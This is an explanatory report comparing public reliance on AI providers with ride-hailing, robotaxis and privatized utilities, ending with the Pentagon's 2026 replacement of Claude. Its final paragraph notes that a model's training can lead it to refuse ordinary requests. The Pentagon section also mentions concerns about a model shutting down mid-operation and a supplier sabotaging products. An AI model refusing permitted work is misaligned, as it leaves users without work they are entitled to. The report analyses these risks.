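Wilson's change fits the definition of displacement more closely than anything in the national figures, because a private company now does work the city used to do. The city is still responsible for the service and can hire another van company when the contract ends. To bring back fixed routes, it would have to buy buses, hire and train drivers, and plan a network. That would be expensive but possible, because many companies and former public employees know how to run buses.

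### Fares after the subsidies ended

These American ridership studies all end by 2018, when rides cost much less than they would a few years later and investors were paying part of the bill. The transport analyst Hubert Horan estimated from Uber's accounts that passengers paid only 41 percent of the cost of their trips in 2015. According to the data company Rakuten Intelligence, the average American fare rose by 92 percent between January 2018 and July 2021. In 2023 Uber reported its first annual operating profit since going public in 2019.

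Critics of low introductory prices had predicted this sequence, and market conditions allowed it. Uber and Lyft together had 98 percent of American ride-hailing in 2018, and a newcomer would have had to attract both drivers and passengers in every city. But the companies did not need to drive out the buses to raise prices, and a shortage of drivers after the first year of the pandemic explains part of the increase. Horan's estimate also implies that, at 2015 costs, fares would have had to more than double just for the companies to break even on a ride.

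Higher ride-hailing fares should have sent some passengers back to the bus, but nobody can say how many, because the pandemic cut bus and train ridership in the same years. The transit ridership losses that researchers measured before 2018 were to a subsidized competitor. A company charging the full cost from the start would probably have taken fewer riders.

Riders who kept taking the bus were partly protected from these effects. Hall and colleagues found that the median minimum Uber fare was $5 when the average transit fare was about $1. People who could not afford Uber did not come to depend on it. Where buses kept running, people who had switched to ride-hailing could also go back. In Innisfil they could not, because the town had no buses.

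### Robotaxis

A robotaxi does the same job as an Uber, with no driver to pay. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest American operator. It carries passengers in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state data to count 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50 percent more than a year earlier.

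No one has yet published an estimate of how many riders robotaxis have taken from transit, and the effect would be hard to detect. If a third of Waymo's California passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or train, as in the San Francisco survey, and each ride carried one person, transit would have lost about 17,000 trips a day across the Bay Area and Los Angeles. San Francisco's city buses alone carried 488,000 a day in 2015. In a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026, only 5 percent had recently taken a driverless ride, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

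Waymo seems to be competing first with human drivers. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that the city's ride-hailing drivers had worked and earned less since Waymo arrived. The timing alone does not prove that Waymo caused this. If it did, many of its passengers had switched from another private service, so fewer would have come from buses.

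Walker (2026), in *The "Waymo Will Make Transit Obsolete" Argument*, disputes the claim by some people in the technology industry that cities should let transit decline because robotaxis will replace it. He argues that a dense city does not have room for everyone to travel by car, with or without a driver. He adds that Waymo costs about as much as Uber and Lyft, or slightly more, so many people cannot afford it. He cites an estimate that a Tesla robotaxi in New York might cost $0.66 a mile, compared with $0.34 for transit. Nobody knows how quickly robotaxi prices will fall, but at those figures transit would still be cheaper.

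Driverless taxis still add to congestion by driving without passengers. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9 percent of their miles empty, up from 41.1 percent in the second quarter. *Why, Robot* (Smith 2026) reports on a study that found driverless taxis spend as much time without passengers as ordinary ones. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers or sent cars to prepare new areas, in which case the share of empty miles could fall again.

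Waymo has also tried to complement public transit, announcing a discount in September 2026 for Bay Area customers who also ride transit. In *Advocates Skeptical About Waymo's 'Transit Rewards' Program* (Rudick, 2026), advocates said the discount could help regional rail but would not make up for poor bus service. Their view matches the pattern in the ride-hailing studies, where trains in large cities fared better than buses.

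### Control through permits

California has kept more control over robotaxis than over most AI services, because a company needs the state's permission to run them. On November 11, 2026, the Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar its cars from freeways, after they had repeatedly driven into construction zones and one had tried to get around a police car that was holding back traffic. The department called the cars' freeway driving an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, including those outside California. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the restriction will last until the company corrects the problems.

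California withdrew permission only for freeway driving, which it considered dangerous, and let the cars keep running on city streets. It did not have to take over the service or find another supplier. The order also affected service outside the state, because Waymo chose to keep its cars off freeways elsewhere while California considered them unsafe.

This kind of control can disrupt service for passengers. Earlier in the year, Waymo had stopped freeway driving in the state for more than two months. Rides in July and August averaged about 288,000 a week, 9 percent below June, and Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with the pause. A regulator can act more freely while public transit is still running. If a city had closed its bus routes because residents could use robotaxis, the regulator would have to weigh the danger on the freeway against leaving people without a way to work.

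Waymo's permits also require it to report its rides, empty miles and collisions to the California Public Utilities Commission, which publishes much of the data. The commission collected trip data from Uber and Lyft too, but refused to share them with local agencies, so the San Francisco researchers had to gather their own from the apps. The published Waymo data still leave out the number of rides in each neighborhood, which researchers would need to repeat the San Francisco study for robotaxis.

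### How far the comparison reaches

Companies sell AI services, like ride-hailing, at low introductory prices, so a public body that measures demand during the discount may overestimate how many people will stay once it ends. Transit ridership losses grew for about three years after ride-hailing arrived, so an eight-week or one-year trial of an AI tutor would be a poor guide to what happens to a school's own program over a decade. The effect on transit also varied with the quality of the public service, which suggests that a chatbot could help a thinly staffed advice office while drawing users from a busy one.

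The comparison between ride-hailing and AI is weaker on cost. Ride-hailing companies have to pay a driver for every trip, so they had to raise fares when investors stopped subsidizing them. The cost of answering a question with AI of a given quality has been falling quickly, so a company may be able to keep its price low without a subsidy. Ride-hailing fares also stayed well above bus fares, which kept many poorer riders on public transit. Free chatbots have no such barrier. AI services could therefore draw away more users than ride-hailing did, including people who had no private alternative before, and keep them for longer.

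Ride-hailing also harmed people who never used it, by adding cars to the road. Diao and colleagues estimated that it lengthened the congested part of the day by 4.5 percent and made the congestion slightly worse, which slows any bus that shares the street. Hall and colleagues also found signs of more traffic, although they thought transit riders' trips might have become shorter. A student who asks a chatbot for help does not slow down the school's tutoring for others. Students who still use the tutoring could be harmed only through budget cuts or the loss of people who would have complained.

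On the other hand, a city owns its streets and can charge drivers to use them, which can push riders back toward public transit, whichever company they had been using. New York began charging drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan in January 2025, and *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) found that transit use then rose substantially above what its models predicted without the charge. Total travel fell only modestly, which suggests that many people switched to transit instead of staying home. A city owns nothing comparable that chatbots must pass through to reach residents.

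Local governments also have less power to license AI. Uber could not operate in upstate New York until June 2017 because the state did not allow it. A chatbot company needs no local permit or staff, and residents can start using its product before the council has discussed it. National governments have more power, and a US order took Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026, but they are unlikely to use that power to protect a town's advice line. A town has the most influence when it is the customer. Innisfil could cap rides and change fares because it was paying for them. A school district that buys an AI tutor can also set conditions, but not for students who sign up on their own.

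## What happened when utilities were privatized

A government that sells its water network can't switch providers the way Wilson, North Carolina, can hire another van company when its contract ends, because nobody will lay a second set of pipes beside the first. Since the 1980s, governments have privatized water, power, roads and parking meters. Some people got better service, while others got neglected sewers or a contract that will bind their city into the 2080s. Several cities have taken their services back.

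### Fewer child deaths in Argentina

Some of the best evidence for privatization comes from Argentina, where private operators took over local water companies in about 30 percent of municipalities during the 1990s. Water is a natural monopoly, meaning that one network can serve an area more cheaply than two. *Water of Life* (2005), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the research, noted that this makes water hard to privatize well. But years of high inflation and budget deficits had left the public companies with little money to repair or extend their networks.

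*Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, 2005) used difference-in-differences to compare child mortality in municipalities that privatized their water services with child mortality in those that did not. The data covered 165,542 child deaths between 1990 and 1999, according to *Could privatizing the sanitation sector help combat infant mortality?*, a summary by the Brazilian research institute IDP.

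Child mortality fell 8 percent in the areas that privatized water services and 26 percent in the poorest of them. To check that water was the cause, Galiani and colleagues compared causes of death. Privatization was associated with fewer deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases, which dirty water spreads, but not with fewer deaths from unrelated causes. A general improvement in health care or incomes would probably have reduced both kinds of death.

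The poorest areas had the most to gain because fewer homes there had piped water, and families without it could seldom afford a safe substitute. Operators also had a reason to expand there, since each new connection added a paying customer.

Other researchers have been less sure that private operators caused networks to expand. Clarke, Kosec and Wallsten (2009), in *Has Private Participation in Water and Sewerage Improved Coverage?*, used household surveys from Argentina, Bolivia and Brazil. The share of households with piped water rose after private companies arrived, but it rose about as much in similar places that kept public operators. Their study measured connections rather than deaths, so it does not rule out that private operators provided cleaner or more reliable water to homes already connected.

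A group led by the French company Suez won the water contract for Buenos Aires in 1993 by offering to cut prices by almost 27 percent. In 2002, during an economic crisis, Argentina's government froze water prices in a currency that had lost most of its value. The two sides could not agree on new terms, and the government canceled the contract in 2006. An international arbitration tribunal later ordered Argentina to pay the foreign investors about $405 million.

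### What private operation does to costs

Private operators can improve a service without making it cheaper. Bel, Fageda and Warner (2010), in *Is private production of public services cheaper than public production?*, collected all the econometric studies of privatization in water distribution and garbage collection. They ran a meta-regression, which treats each study's result as a data point, to find out why the results differed. They found no systematic support for private companies costing less. The results depended on the period, the type of service and the policy environment. They advised governments to focus less on who delivers a service and more on its cost structure, the expense of managing contracts and the amount of competition.

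*Is Contracting out of Public Services still the Great Panacea?* (Petersen, Hjelmar and Vrangbæk, 2018) reviewed 49 newer studies and found that contracting out saved some money. The savings were larger for technical services, such as garbage collection, than for social services, such as care for the elderly. They had shrunk over time and were about twice as large in English-speaking countries as elsewhere. Few of the studies measured quality reliably, so some of the savings may have come from cutting parts of the service that the contracts didn't specify.

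The size of the buyer also matters. *Water Under the Bridge* (Chong, Saussier and Silverman, 2015) compared water prices over a decade in French towns, which can either run their own service or hire a company. Small towns paid more when a company ran the service, but large towns did not. Large towns were also less likely to renew with a company that charged too much, while small towns tended to renew anyway. A large town probably has the staff to take the work back, which limits what the company can charge, as in the earlier hold-up example.

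### How Thames Water ran up its debt

The British government sold the ten regional water authorities of England and Wales in 1989, after writing off about £5 billion of their debt. Each became a private monopoly in its region. Customers could not switch companies, so a new regulator, Ofwat, was to protect them by setting prices, and it tried to imitate the pressure of competition. Every five years it estimates what an efficient company would need to spend, largely by comparing the companies with one another, and limits what each may collect from customers. A company that spends less than its allowance can keep some of the difference.

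Water privatization worked fairly well at first. In *Speech on the Independent Water Commission final report*, Cunliffe says the decades after privatization brought more investment, cleaner beaches and better wastewater treatment. Leakage in England has fallen by 41 percent since 1989, mostly in the 1990s. Customers paid for much of this through their bills, which rose on average by about 40 percent after inflation in the first 25 years.

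Thames Water, which supplies about 16 million customers in and around London, shows how the system later failed. Its owners had a strong incentive to borrow. Suppose a water company has £10 billion of pipes and treatment works, earns 6 percent a year on them and can borrow at 4 percent. The table gives the owners' return for two levels of debt, in a normal year and in a bad year when the company earns only 3 percent.

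| | Owners' money | Interest | Owners' return, normal year | Owners' return, bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 billion of debt | £5 billion | £200 million | £400 million (8%) | £100 million (2%) |
| £8 billion of debt | £2 billion | £320 million | £280 million (14%) | −£20 million (−1%) |

Moving from the first row to the second also lets the owners take £3 billion out of the company. They earn a higher return on the money they leave in and have less to lose if the company fails. Customers gain nothing from the extra debt, and the company has less money to fall back on when a treatment plant breaks down.

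A group of investors led by the Australian bank Macquarie owned Thames Water from 2006 to 2017. In that time the company's debt roughly tripled to more than £10 billion, and it paid about £2.7 billion in dividends. Macquarie has replied that Thames also invested around £11 billion in its network. A water company can do both by borrowing to invest and using the income from bills to pay dividends.

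Ofwat could have objected to the borrowing but had little power to stop it. Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that for much of the past 20 years governments had encouraged Ofwat to regulate more lightly and keep bills down. Ofwat had neither the powers nor the skills to supervise the companies' finances.

### Pipes that nobody inspected

The government appointed Cunliffe to lead the Independent Water Commission, a review of the industry, and its *Final Report* (2025) made 88 recommendations. The report traced part of the damage to the way Ofwat set spending limits. From 2014 each company received a single allowance for running costs, maintenance and new projects, so that it could choose the cheapest solution. The commission warned that this also rewarded companies for putting off repairs. A company that replaced fewer old pipes than planned could count the unspent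 money as an efficiency saving, then spend it elsewhere or pay it out as dividends.

Ofwat also based maintenance allowances largely on past spending. If a company needed £300 million for repairs but had been spending £200 million, its next allowance could start from the lower figure, and the shortfall would continue. When the Scottish regulator stopped relying on past failures and assessed the future condition of the network, it concluded that maintenance had been materially underfunded.

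Nobody knows the size of the English backlog, because Ofwat last oversaw a full assessment more than 20 years ago and the companies have not mapped all their pipes. Cunliffe said a pumping station that supplies a third of Londoners is just over 50 years old and "on its last legs". If it failed, the Canary Wharf business district would lose its water. Replacing it will cost £400 million and take at least seven years.

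Water companies have repeatedly released large quantities of sewage into rivers and the sea, and Terra Daily's *UK govt opposes private rescue bid for Thames Water* reports that critics blame underinvestment in old sewers. The companies collected many of the pollution samples themselves and sent them to the environmental regulator, which did not have the staff or technology to check them properly.

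Private ownership may not have been the decisive factor. The Independent Water Commission compared public and private water systems in several countries and, according to Cunliffe, found no evidence that ownership caused differences in performance. The commission reports that 66 percent of water bodies in Scotland, where the public owns the water company, have good ecological status, compared with 16 percent in England. But in the Netherlands, where water companies are also public, none did in 2010. Population density and farm pollution also make it hard to attribute these differences to ownership. Scotland has 70 people per square kilometer, while England has 438.

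The government had told the commission not to consider nationalization, so it could not recommend public ownership whatever its comparison showed. It mainly proposed merging Ofwat with the other water regulators, reserving money for repairs, and letting the merged regulator limit companies' debt and block unsuitable buyers. The government quickly agreed to abolish Ofwat, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

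### A company too essential to punish

Thames Water asked its shareholders for £1 billion in June 2023. They agreed to provide £750 million but in March 2024 refused to hand over promised money, calling the company's business plan "uninvestable" under Ofwat's conditions, according to MyFinanceReporter's *Thames Water Creditors Propose Enhanced £1 Billion Rescue Package* (2025). Lenders then kept the company going with an emergency loan of up to £3 billion.

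In May 2025 Ofwat fined Thames £104.5 million for failures in its wastewater business and £18.2 million for dividends it should not have paid, a total of £122.7 million. The BBC's *Thames Water fined £122.7m in biggest ever penalty* reported that earlier that month the company's chief executive had told members of Parliament that its survival depended on Ofwat being lenient. Ofwat later agreed to let the company pay in installments, and by November 2025 it had paid a fifth (Katz, 2025, *Letter from Lord Katz to Baroness Blower*). A fine normally punishes shareholders by reducing their profits, but at a company with no profits it uses up money that could have repaired sewers. The regulator's main punishment therefore also threatened the service.

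The company's lenders have since offered to take it over through a consortium called London & Valley Water. The government objected to their March 2026 offer. In Defra's *Environment Secretary of State's letter to Ofwat* (2026), the minister, Emma Reynolds, wrote that the offer would switch off some penalties, lower performance standards and delay some investments by up to ten years, including projects important for safe drinking water. She was also concerned that customers would pay too much for these concessions. Like Oakland's cable company after it won its franchise, the lenders asked for easier terms when the public had few good alternatives.

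Their offers did improve. The consortium first proposed writing off about 20 percent of what its members were owed, then 25 percent in October 2025. By March 2026 it was offering to cancel 30 percent of the Class A debt, the largest category, and all of the lower-ranking Class B debt. The December proposal raised the Class A figure to 40 percent, or £6.4 billion. According to *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat* (Wraight, 2026), the proposal would also bring in £3.5 billion of new equity, pay the outstanding fines without charging customers for them, and pay no dividends before April 2035 unless the company returned to the stock market first. Reuters' *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026) adds that the government would get a "golden share", a special share that can carry a veto over decisions such as a change of control.

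The threat of public control probably helped produce these improvements, though the company's worsening finances may also have persuaded lenders to accept larger losses. Waiting was also expensive, as Thames's net debt rose from £16.8 billion to £18.5 billion in the year to March 2026 (Wraight, 2026, *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors*).

Under existing law, the High Court can put a failing water company into special administration, which places it under temporary public control while the water keeps running. Only the environment secretary, or Ofwat with the secretary's consent, can ask for this, and only if the company is insolvent or has seriously breached its duties (Mortimer, 2026, *Zack Polanski Attacks Labour's Water Industry Links*). Ministers have argued that Thames Water does not meet that test. Good Law Project, a campaign group, replies in *Thames Water* (2026) that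 the company has breached its license for more than two years and survives only because Ofwat accepted its recovery plan. The group argues that Thames would immediately be insolvent if Ofwat rejected the plan.

Officials have also said that a takeover would be expensive because the government would have to get a good price for the lenders. Good Law Project answers that the law puts the water service first. No court has settled the dispute for Thames. As of early December 2026, Thames's board had recommended the lenders' proposal and Ofwat had not decided on it. Creditors were scheduled to vote on postponing debts due in 2027, with a court hearing to follow on January 13.

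### Chicago's parking meters

In England the government kept a regulator that could revise prices every five years, whereas Chicago put the terms into a single contract. In December 2008 the city leased its 36,000 parking meters for 75 years to a company led by the bank Morgan Stanley, which paid about $1.16 billion. The city council approved the deal by 40 votes to 5, two days after the mayor announced it. The city was short of money in a recession and spent most of the payment within a few years.

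By 2013, the price of an hour's parking had risen from 25 cents to $2 in many neighborhoods and from $3 to $6.50 downtown. Higher prices can be good policy because they free up spaces, but the city could have raised them itself and kept the money.

In a June 2009 report, the city's inspector general, David Hoffman, estimated that the meters would have been worth about $2.13 billion to the city if it had kept them and charged the same rates. By his estimate, the city accepted $974 million, or 46 percent, less than they were worth. City officials disputed the calculation, which depended heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which an analyst reduces the value of future income for each year until it arrives. For example, an income of $100 million a year for 75 years is worth about $1.65 billion today at a rate of 6 percent and only $1 billion at 10 percent.

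Investors use a high discount rate when future income is risky. Chicago's contract removed much of the risk by requiring the city to compensate the company for lost revenue. If the city closes a street for a festival or replaces parking spaces with a bus lane, it may have to pay for the lost income or provide spaces elsewhere. The company also billed the city tens of millions of dollars for free parking by people with disabilities. These guarantees are a reason to use a lower discount rate, which supports Hoffman's view that the price was too low.

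The clauses affect decisions that have little to do with parking. A council that wants to add a bike lane in 2050 will have to consider how many meters it would remove, although few council members will have been adults when the city signed the deal. Chicago also leased its downtown garages for 99 years in 2006. After the city allowed a competing garage to open nearby, arbitrators ordered the city to pay the leaseholder about $58 million.

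Chicago has changed some details of its parking meter lease. In 2013 Mayor Rahm Emanuel negotiated free Sunday parking in many neighborhoods in exchange for longer paid hours on other days. But drivers who challenged the 75-year monopoly under antitrust law lost in a federal appeals court in 2023, because state law had allowed the city to make the deal. By then the company had collected more than it paid for the lease, which still had about 60 years left.

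### Taking a service back

Cunliffe recalled that in 1905 the Metropolitan Water Board took over London's private water suppliers to create a single public system. More recent public takeovers differ mainly in whether the private operator's contract had run out.

Paris had paid two companies since 1985 to distribute its water, one on each bank of the Seine. Their contracts expired at the end of 2009, and the city did not renew them. Its new public company, Eau de Paris, reported saving about €35 million in its first year, and the city cut the price of water by 8 percent in 2011. Paris owned the network throughout and already controlled the company that produced the water, so it had managers who understood the system. It still had to combine employees from several organizations with different pay and conditions. The reported saving is relative to the year before, so it does not show what Paris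 would have paid if it had held a competitive tender for new contracts.

Other governments had to pay to leave early.

| Place | What the government had done | How it ended | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Hired two water distributors for 25 years | Let the contracts expire in 2009 | None for ending the contracts |
| Berlin | Sold 49.9% of its water company in 1999 for about €1.7 billion | Bought the shares back in 2012 and 2013 | About €1.2 billion |
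| Indianapolis | Hired a water operator for 20 years in 2002 | Ended the contract about a decade early | $29 million |
| Buenos Aires | Gave an operator a 30-year contract in 1993 | Canceled it in 2006 | About $405 million, by order of a tribunal |

The payments are not directly comparable because Berlin got back shares in a profitable company, while Indianapolis paid only to end a contract. Berlin's residents had voted in 2011 to force publication of the secret sale agreements, which had guaranteed the private shareholders a return.

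The Transnational Institute, a research group that supports public ownership, counted more than 1,400 cases worldwide between 2000 and 2019 in which governments took a service back or created a new public one. These cases show that governments can take services back, but the list includes only successes, so it can't be used to estimate how often they try and fail. It also mixes water systems with school cafeterias and newly founded energy companies.

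Surveys of American local governments give a more balanced picture because they track services brought back in-house as well as those contracted out. *Insourcing and Outsourcing* (Warner and Hefetz, 2012) found that between 2002 and 2007 governments took back roughly as many services as they newly contracted out. Governments that took services back most often cited poor quality, followed by insufficient savings. Many of these services, such as mowing parks, are easier to take back than a water network under a long lease because a city needs only staff and some equipment to restart them.

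### What separated the good outcomes from the bad

Argentina's private operators did best at adding new household connections, which were easy to count and brought in revenue. England's water companies could make money by neglecting pipes that nobody inspected. Both countries needed a lot of investment, but that was a reason to bring in private money only where the contract or regulator made the company spend it on the right things.

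Competition helped mostly when a company was being chosen. Thames's customers could not leave, so they depended on the regulator, Ofwat, to protect them. A large French town could also replace its operator when the contract ended, if it still knew how to run the service. Long contracts delayed that opportunity. Paris had to wait 25 years, and Chicago must wait 75, with compensation clauses that make even small changes expensive in the meantime.

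Bad regulators and bad contracts don't explain all of these cases. Argentina's currency crisis would have strained any price agreement, and Britain's governments chose low bills over faster repairs. A publicly owned water company can make the same choice, and Scotland's regulator found underfunded maintenance in a public system.

### What AI services share with water

The greatest difference between AI services and privatized utilities is that a ministry can choose among several companies' AI models, while a household in London has one water supplier. A water company can also neglect its pipes for decades before customers notice, but an AI company that stops improving its model soon falls behind its rivals. A city would not pay for a 75-year lease on an AI service, and a company would struggle to profit from one.

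A government could still repeat Chicago's mistake with something that lasts longer than an AI model. For example, it could give one company exclusive use of its health records or school data for decades in return for a cheap service. Competitors with better models would then lack the data they needed, and the exclusive right would block competition the way ownership of the pipes does in water supply.

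Neglect can also stay hidden, as in the earlier example of a helpline that gave worse answers to unusual callers. The English companies sampled their own wastewater, and the environmental regulator relied on their results. An agency would be in a similar position if it relied on a provider's reports of its system's accuracy without testing the system itself.

A lack of public money is less often an obstacle for AI than it was for Argentina's water, because a public body can run an open-weight model without paying to train one. Governments therefore have less reason to hand over a whole function to attract investment. A town without engineers may still need a company to run the model, as small French towns need one to run their water systems.

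An AI service would be harder than a water supply to keep running if its provider failed. Thames Water's pipes will stay in the ground whoever owns the company, its engineers will still know how to run them, and a court can put the company into special administration to keep the service going. Companies that sell AI models have no equivalent process. If one went bankrupt, creditors could sell its trained models or withdraw them from use, and the computers might belong to a cloud company that wanted to be paid. A public agency could legally keep using a model only if its contract or an open license gave it that right.

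A regulator of AI companies could also face Ofwat's problem with fines, since a large penalty on a company that is still losing money could endanger services that public bodies use. Whether officials would hesitate to impose one depends on how quickly those bodies could replace the services.

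## How hard it is for a public body to replace its AI provider

In 2026 the US Department of Defense removed Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from its classified systems and moved the work to other companies' models. The change took about seven months and is the best-documented case of a public body replacing an AI provider. Other users lost access to AI models or cloud services for hours or weeks in 2025 and 2026, because of technical faults or, in one case, a government order. Hardly anyone has published what these interruptions cost, so most of the evidence covers how long they lasted and what people could use in the meantime.

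### The dispute over permitted uses

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Defense Department from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an AI platform for the department's staff, and the department insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier would have a veto over the department.

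On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions or declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation the same day. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products.

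Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court, San Francisco | Suspended the orders of Trump and Hegseth and the designation under one law |
| April 8 | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the other law |
| August 27 | District court, San Francisco | Ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism |
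| September 25 | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one |

The Washington court refused to intervene in April because it did not want to manage how the Department of War obtained AI during a military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to do so.

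These rulings hardly affected the Pentagon's timetable, because none of them required it to keep Claude. Rita Lin, the judge in San Francisco, said in March that the department could still move to other providers. A week after her August ruling, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. The rulings mattered more to civilian agencies and military contractors, because Lin blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

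### What was quick and what was slow

Replacing the model itself takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, which quoted a source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on classified networks. The other steps are slower. A new model has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified network. Engineers then have to rebuild each connection between the model and other software, and staff have to learn how the new model behaves.

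Security approval can take longest. The department spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a top-secret clearance. It did not have to start again with the replacements, because OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI already had defense contracts. xAI became the second company approved for classified use in the week of Trump's order, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. But the department was still testing replacements for its classified systems in early June, according to Tech Times's *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

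Many of the connections belonged to contractors. Trade associations told Lin's court that companies had to re-engineer products they sold to the government. An investor said that ten of his firm's defense start-ups were replacing Claude, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about the first months with a new model, when staff who had learned to catch Claude's typical mistakes would keep looking for those while the replacement made different ones. The switch would affect the heaviest users most, because they had built their own workflows around Claude.

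On September 10 Emil Michael, the department's head of technology, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, which would put the department about a month behind its own deadline. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to plan operations, had switched "months ago". The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Six days later Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on television that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no operational impact.

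Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Department of Health and Human Services gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025 under the $1 deal. After Trump's order, it told staff it was disabling the service but would preserve their user history, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems within a week. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3.

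Agencies could stop using Claude because they had used it largely for drafting, summarizing or writing code, which staff could do themselves or with another chatbot. Some had to interrupt work. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude. The health department announced the cut-off and three days later, on March 2, told its employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Agencies would do better to find out how much they depend on a supplier before they cut it off.

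### One model beneath several products

A public body can buy from several companies and still depend on one model. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) points out that Palantir built Claude into its platforms, Microsoft built it into its Copilot assistant and Amazon offered it through its Bedrock service. All of these products are widely used in the federal government. A department with a contract for each might have thought it had three independent suppliers, even if it was using Claude through all of them.

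Goodwin and Salem also worry about Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that many programmers use to write software. Nobody can reliably tell which code it wrote, so no agency could prove that it had removed all of it. This is a serious problem for a government that believes a company might sabotage its own products. It matters less for keeping services running, because finished software still works without the tool that wrote it, although the agency would need someone who could maintain the code.

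Intermediary companies can also make switching easier. Microsoft and Amazon offer other developers' models through the same products. Sankar said that people who build applications on Palantir's software choose which models to use, and that demand for this choice was driving the company's commercial growth (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir had to keep its product working for the Pentagon, so it did much of the replacement itself. But the Pentagon now depends more on Palantir, and no comparable event has shown how long it would take to replace Palantir.

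### Two readings of the Pentagon case

Goodwin and Salem see the dispute as evidence that critical government work had come to depend on a system that one company could disrupt. Michael partly agreed, calling it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", though he was less concerned about disputes than about the model falling behind its rivals. The phase-out is further evidence of dependence. The government described Anthropic as an urgent threat but kept its product on classified networks for half a year. Goodwin and Salem take this as a sign that the threat was not the real motive. If the threat was the real motive, the delay shows that the department could not act on it quickly.

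Other companies could supply a model that summarized documents, but for some of the most advanced work, government officials apparently still wanted Anthropic's. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, White House officials met the company's chief executive to discuss working together on Mythos, its newest model, which was unusually skilled in cybersecurity. News reports cited in Lin's order said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Mythos.

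The case also supports the opposite reading, that the Pentagon needed only about seven months to replace the one model it had relied on, during a military conflict. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost it as a customer, which hold-up theory would not predict for a supplier with a locked-in buyer. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok faster.

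Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar, whose company sells the platform, both had reasons to describe the change as painless. Neither published measurements. A less enthusiastic official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on GenAI.mil, which did not let staff build AI agents or connect it to their email, so the complaint is not evidence that the new models were worse.

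Few public bodies have the Pentagon's advantages. Three large companies already held contracts and wanted the work, and the president could order the change without considering the cost. Claude was also fairly easy to remove. Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot placed on top of existing software, and it had no direct control over weapons. A benefits office that had dismissed its caseworkers and relied on AI to assess claims would find it harder to replace its provider, even if the new model was just as good.

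### Who can switch a model off

The appeals court in Washington worried that a model with too many restrictions might shut down in the middle of an operation. Lin found that Anthropic could not shut down the copies the Pentagon was using. The company supplied a finished model that ran on systems it could not access. It could not see what the military typed, and it could update the model only by supplying a new one, which the department would test first. The limits on surveillance and weapons existed only in the contract. However, a model's training can still lead it to refuse ordinary requests, whoever holds the copy.

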